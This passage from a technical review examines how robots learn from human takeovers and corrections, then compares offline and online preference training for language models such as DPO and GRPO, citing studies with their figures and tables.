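PreferenceFlow also depends heavily on limits to its guidance. When Tang and colleagues used only the preference loss, they had to weaken the guidance until the robot was stable, and success was then 69%, the same as with no guidance. The full method adds a penalty on steep gradients and another that keeps the guidance weak near demonstrated actions. The direction of the labels matters too, since success fell to 63.5% when the researchers randomly reversed labels.

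### What the timing of a correction reveals

The timing of a takeover suggests how the person judged the steps before it. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) studied 876 corrections by people supervising a robot arm that picked up and placed objects. To build preferences from each correction, they ranked the person's path above the one the robot had planned. They also ranked each state before the takeover below the state preceding it, assuming that people step in after watching things deteriorate.

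Preferences from after the takeover were best for working out where the person wanted the object to go, while preferences from before it were best for predicting when the person would step in. The average error in predicting that time was 0.94 seconds with preferences from before the takeover and 1.18 seconds with those from after it. A model that combined the two kinds did well at both tasks, including for people whose corrections it had not seen in training.

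Wang and Fitzgerald also tried assuming that the robot's behaviour improves up to some point and then gets worse, which seems more realistic for a robot that starts well. On both tests, this assumption did worse than assuming a steady decline. They haven't yet used the learned values to train a robot, so it is unclear whether timing helps a robot act better. They also left out corrections in the last 10% of the robot's path, even though people often wait until the end of a task to step in, according to *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026).

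### Is the person's action really better?

All of these preference methods assume that the person's action is better than the robot's, at least when the person takes over. *Q-OIL* (2026) tests this with eight people who supervised simulated robots on three tasks. The human action had the higher optimal Q-value in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. By this standard, a learner that always ranks the human action first would be wrong 30% to 48% of the time, about the same as the human error rates in the studies of stored comparisons.

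The figures may exaggerate the harm. Many of the wrong labels could be between actions that are almost equally good, since one action rarely changes much. A rescue can also be worthwhile overall even if its first action is no better than the robot's. Such a first action would still be a problem for PACT, which takes its preference from the first step of each takeover, when the person may still be getting hold of the controls.

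The timing of interventions is also unreliable. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had two operators watch 100 videos of robot failures five times each and mark when they would step in. For both operators, more than half of the times differed by over a third of a second between viewings. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds.

Such delays can cause a fixed labelling window to miss the mistake. HAPO's ten steps cover half a second on a robot that acts 20 times a second. If a person intervenes three seconds after a mistake, HAPO labels the half second before the intervention as undesirable and the mistake as desirable. PACT can look further back, but only if the mistake shows up as a drop in estimated progress.

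GAINS handles inconsistent timing by penalizing the robot for each takeover and learning the range of possible returns, not just the average. The robot then prefers actions whose worst outcomes are less bad. In simulation, people chose when to intervene and trained policies supplied the corrective actions, so the test largely separates bad timing from bad corrections. In the box-arranging task, GAINS reached 94% success, 44 percentage points more than *RLIF* (2023), an earlier method that also penalizes takeovers.

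People's expectations of the robot also affect when they take over. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people each supervised a robot arm for 64 attempts. The robot was set to succeed without help in 75% of attempts for half the people and in 25% for the other half.

| | Competent robot | Poor robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
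| Attempts that would have succeeded, but the person corrected | 9.8% | 2.0% |
| Attempts that would have failed, and the person did not correct | 2.8% | 11.3% |

People also stepped in earlier with the competent robot. When it took the most direct route, people corrected it with about 14% of its path remaining, compared with 5% for the poor robot. Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a capable robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt.

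At these rates, about 23% of takeovers from the competent robot would be unnecessary, compared with under 1% from the poor robot. Takeovers may therefore become less reliable as the robot improves. Early in training, the bigger risk is that people let mistakes pass, and HAPO would label those mistakes as desirable. Wang and colleagues consider missed corrections more harmful than unnecessary ones, which at least show the robot a correct way to do the task.

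Operators can also explicitly approve the policy's predictions. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026), the policy keeps predicting its next actions while the person is in control, and the program uses these predictions as the rejected option in each pair. If the person inspects the latest prediction and then hands back control, the program treats that prediction as accepted and leaves it out of the rejected set. This at least avoids training the policy against an action that the person has just approved.

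### Preferences on top of interaction

PACT's results show that preferences can make interaction more productive. PACT and HIL-SERL both trained robots in the real world with a person ready to take over, and PACT needed 22% less training time. Neither method learned from preferences alone, so the comparison can't show whether preferences could replace interaction. Results from ReF-HIL and predictive preference learning can't show this either, because both methods keep collecting experience throughout training.

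HAPO and PreferenceFlow come closer because each round of training uses data the robot has already collected. But those data come from live operation, in states the robot's own policy reached, and a person had to carry out the better action there. None of this information is available for OAP's queries about old recordings.

A direct test would start with one policy and one set of recordings. One group of operators would supervise the robot and take over when necessary, while another would spend the same amount of time comparing actions in recorded states, with the robot switched off. If the policies trained on the two groups' preferences performed equally well, that would suggest that the person's judgement matters more than the live correction.

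## Do language models learn as well from stored preferences as from online feedback?

In most controlled comparisons, a language model improves more when it trains on judgments of its own latest responses than when it trains on a fixed set of stored preferences. "Online" has a narrower meaning here than it does for a robot. The model writes new responses and, in most studies, another model judges them, so no person answers new questions and nothing in the outside world reacts. Stored preferences can work better when the judging model is unreliable.

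### What counts as an action

A language model receives a prompt and writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Researchers usually treat the prompt as the state and the whole response as a single action. Trying an action takes only computing time, and a developer can discard a bad response before anyone reads it.

Human judgement is expensive, so developers often collect human comparisons once and use them to train a reward model, which can then score any number of new responses.

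It is easy to confuse the form of the feedback with the source of the responses. Feedback can be a preference between two responses or a numerical score, and the responses can be stored or fresh. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, treats these as separate choices, and all four combinations exist:

| | Stored responses | Fresh responses from the current model |
| --- | --- | --- |
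| Preference between two | Offline DPO | Online DPO |
| Numerical score | Imitating the highest-scoring stored response | PPO and GRPO |

### How DPO learns from a pair

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO) in 2023 as a way to train on comparisons without a separate reward model. It starts from a common training goal, which is to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

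Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage of training. The KL divergence measures how far the new model $\pi$ has moved from it, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving. The best policy for a given reward satisfies

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The term $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. What remains is a difference in reward that the developer can calculate from the language model's own probabilities. Putting that difference into the Bradley-Terry model gives the DPO loss for a preferred response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$:

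$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function.

The loss depends only on how the two responses' probabilities change relative to each other. With $\beta$ at 0.1, two very different results of training can have the same loss:

| | Preferred response | Rejected response | Everything else | Loss |
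| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 1% | 1% | 98% | 0.693 |
| Preferred response gains | 2% | 0.5% | 97.5% | 0.626 |
| Both responses lose | 0.5% | 0.125% | 99.375% | 0.626 |

In the last row, the model has become half as likely to give the preferred response. The lost probability has gone to responses that nobody compared, which could be better or much worse.

*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) describes a model whose answers must follow a strict format. With a low $\beta$, offline DPO often led the model to break the format, because the stored pairs did not constrain responses outside them. Online training with GRPO avoided this by penalizing each badly formatted response as soon as the model produced it.

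### Does the data cover what the model will write?

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this weakness in a theorem about coverage. In a simple version of its counterexample, the starting model gives two equally good responses half the time each and never gives a third. A policy that gives each of the first two 40% of the time and the third, which could be gibberish, 20% of the time fits every stored comparison perfectly.

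To rule this out, DPO needs what Song and colleagues call global coverage. For every policy the model could learn and every response $y$, there has to be a limit $C$ such that

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C$$

If the starting model writes some response once in a billion attempts, a policy that always writes it needs a $C$ of a billion. The error bound for DPO grows in proportion to $C$. Online training needs such a limit only for policies fairly close to the starting model. Online training measures the KL divergence on the model's own new responses, so it would detect and penalize a drift towards the third response. The proof also assumes that the reward model's scores are bounded.

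Song and colleagues used this idea in HyPO, a method that trains on stored pairs with DPO and applies the KL penalty to fresh responses that nobody judges. On a summarization task with Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, the win rate judged by GPT-4 rose from 44.4% with DPO to 50.5% with HyPO. Fresh responses can therefore help even without feedback on their quality, although HyPO still scored below published results for PPO, which uses a reward model.

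Later theory strengthens the case for collecting new data during training. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that coverage can improve as the model trains on its own new responses. If a learner is limited to responses from the starting model, the number of comparisons it needs grows with $C/\varepsilon^2$, where $C$ is here a related measure of coverage and $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable error.

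But coverage does not explain everything. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared stored and fresh responses using the same loss, a close relative of DPO's. They trained models with 770 million parameters on four public data sets and used a model with 11 billion parameters as the judge in place of humans. Fresh responses led to a higher peak win rate on all four data sets.

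They then saved every response from the online run, shuffled them, and trained a new model on them. Although this model was trained on the same responses and judgements as the online one, it did little better on most data sets than a model trained on the original stored pairs. The exception was a set of chatbot comparisons, where it came close to the online result. Light shuffling did no harm, but heavy shuffling hurt performance significantly. A comparison therefore seems most useful while the model is still likely to write the responses being compared.

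Offline training improved the starting model only slightly, even when a fully trained online model wrote both responses in each stored pair. Pairs worked better if at least one response came from the starting model. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) likewise reports that a model can learn from a pair whose preferred response is weak. But *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds that the quality of the preferred response matters most, so the evidence is mixed.

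Tang and colleagues also found that models trained offline were better at judging stored pairs than models trained online, but wrote worse responses. The offline models picked the better stored response 60% to 70% of the time, compared with about half the time or less for the online models.

### How often do responses need refreshing?

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied how often the model generated new training responses. They started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. In offline training, all the responses came from this starting model. In semi-online training, they came from a copy updated to the latest version every 5 to 100 steps, and in online training they came from the latest version at every step.

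A program checked the final answers to maths problems, and a reward model scored the chat responses. The table shows accuracy on the Math500 test and scores on two chat tests judged by GPT-4o.

| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
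| Online GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

The model learned about as well from preferences as from scores, with DPO and GRPO finishing within four points of each other on every test. Using stored responses instead of fresh ones made a much bigger difference. Offline DPO achieved just over half of online DPO's gain on Math500 and about a quarter of it on AlpacaEval.

The responses didn't have to come from the latest version of the model. In maths, updating every 100 steps gave a score of 58.9, as good as updating at every step. The same interval made chat training unstable, so Lanchantin and colleagues used intervals of 5 and 10 steps for chat.

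The maths results are more trustworthy than the chat results because a program can check maths answers, while the chat reward model tended to favour longer responses. Online DPO on chat prompts alone nearly doubled the AlpacaEval score but cut Math500 accuracy from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on chat and maths together avoided this drop, with scores of 57.3 on Math500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval.

### Where does the improvement come from?

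Fresh responses can help even when the reward model learned from the same stored comparisons. This is surprising because, as Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, passing data through a reward model can only lose information about human preferences. They also prove that online and offline training reach the same solution if the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same set of rewards and each is trained perfectly.

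In practice they still found a gap. They trained Pythia models to summarize text, using DPO with the same starting model and settings for both kinds of training. For online training, the model generated 25 summaries per prompt, and they used the reward model to select the best and worst as a new pair. Online training had a win rate 10 to 12 percentage points higher, regardless of how much of the preference data they used. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely helped, so the advantage doesn't come simply from having more examples.

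Swamy and colleagues argue that online training does better because judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can learn to judge from limited data, and online training then searches only for policies that do well by that simple standard. Offline DPO has to learn to write summaries directly.

Two experiments tested this on tasks where judging a summary should be no easier than writing one. In the first, the summaries were only two words long, and online training added about one point at most. In the second, summaries were scored by their word overlap with a hidden reference summary, and online training added nothing.

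Both results fit the proposed explanation, but also fit others. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than longer ones, so stored pairs cover them better. A reward model without access to the hidden reference will also score overlap inaccurately, and inaccurate scores would make online training less useful for any task.

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, tested how much of the gap comes from having a separate reward model. Their offline method, DP3O, never trains the language model on new responses. It trains a reward model on the stored pairs and uses that model's predicted probabilities to soften DPO's labels. If the reward model gives the preferred response only a 60% chance of winning, DP3O pushes the two responses apart less strongly than DPO would.

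They compared DP3O with offline DPO and with iterative DPO, which generates and judges new responses in three rounds. All three used Pythia 2.8B and the same initial data. The table shows average win rates against two sets of reference responses. The lower rows show results with some preference labels reversed.

| Labels reversed | Offline DPO | DP3O | Iterative DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 63.3% | 68.0% | 72.7% |
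| 30% | 49.1% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| 45% | 37.6% | 39.9% | 11.3% |

With clean labels, the separate reward model closed half the gap without any fresh responses, which presumably account for the other half. The paper describes DP3O as comparable to iterative DPO, but DP3O was almost five points behind.

With 45% of the labels reversed, training on fresh responses did severe damage. Iterative DPO generates several responses and trains on the pair that the reward model ranks furthest apart, so it tends to select the reward model's largest errors. Overestimation in offline reinforcement learning has a similar cause.

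### When stored pairs do as well, and when fresh ones do much better

*CroCo* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) reports good results from stored pairs for two models trained in seven European languages. For each prompt, the model wrote 64 responses and a reward model scored them. The model then trained with DPO on a stored pair containing the best response and a clearly weaker one. The larger model, EuroLLM-9B, beat its original version in 54% to 58% of open-ended comparisons in every language. Online training did not improve on this, and stored responses from other sources were less useful.

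The quality of the judge may explain why the result differs from Lanchantin and colleagues'. The reward model in *CroCo* learned preferences only from English examples, and the longer a model trains against a flawed judge, the more it can exploit the flaws. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) gives more direct evidence that the judge matters, because online DPO did substantially worse when a weak language model replaced a dedicated reward model, even though both had about half a billion parameters. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) adds that the better source of responses can depend on how far training has progressed.

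The largest advantage for online training comes from a study that also collected new judgements during training. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, updating both it and its reward model after every 64 new comparisons. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the model matched offline training with 200,000. If a person took a minute per comparison, that would save about 3,000 hours of work.

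Part of the saving comes from choosing better questions. For each prompt, the program generated 16 responses and asked about the pair whose predicted outcome varied most across 100 small reward networks. A larger model trained on human feedback simulated the answers, so the study did not test the method with inconsistent or tired people. Asghari and colleagues also extrapolate to a thousandfold saving at a million comparisons.

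### What carries over to control tasks

OAP already does part of what online DPO does, because each round of queries covers the current policy's actions. The language model results suggest this is a good design. They also suggest OAP could benefit from more frequent rounds, since it trains for 100,000 steps between them. However, its training steps are not directly comparable to those of language models.

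The benefit of a separate reward model also has a parallel in OAP, which performed much worse without RankNet.

But OAP's states stay fixed, which is a much bigger limitation for a robot than for a language model. A language model can write a complete new response to a stored prompt, and the effect of each token is known in advance because it just extends the text. A robot's new action leads to a state that nobody can observe without a trial or an accurate simulator.

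Live trials also give a robot more information. Tang and colleagues note that online reinforcement learning ordinarily receives true rewards, whereas their language models received only feedback from a model trained on the old comparisons. DPO also has no critic that learns from its own estimates, so it doesn't spread errors through Bellman updates. Both conditions should have favoured stored preferences, but they still usually lost. This gives some reason to expect a larger gap in control, although the algorithms differ too much to predict one safely from these results.

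The case for avoiding trials is much weaker for language models, because a bad response in training rarely hurts anyone. Cost can still be a reason to avoid them when the model acts as an agent. *OffSeeker* (2026) used DPO on about 21,000 stored pairs of attempts to train a model for long research tasks without the expense of online training. Swamy and colleagues predict that online training has its largest advantage on tasks like these, which require long-range planning, but they have not tested this.
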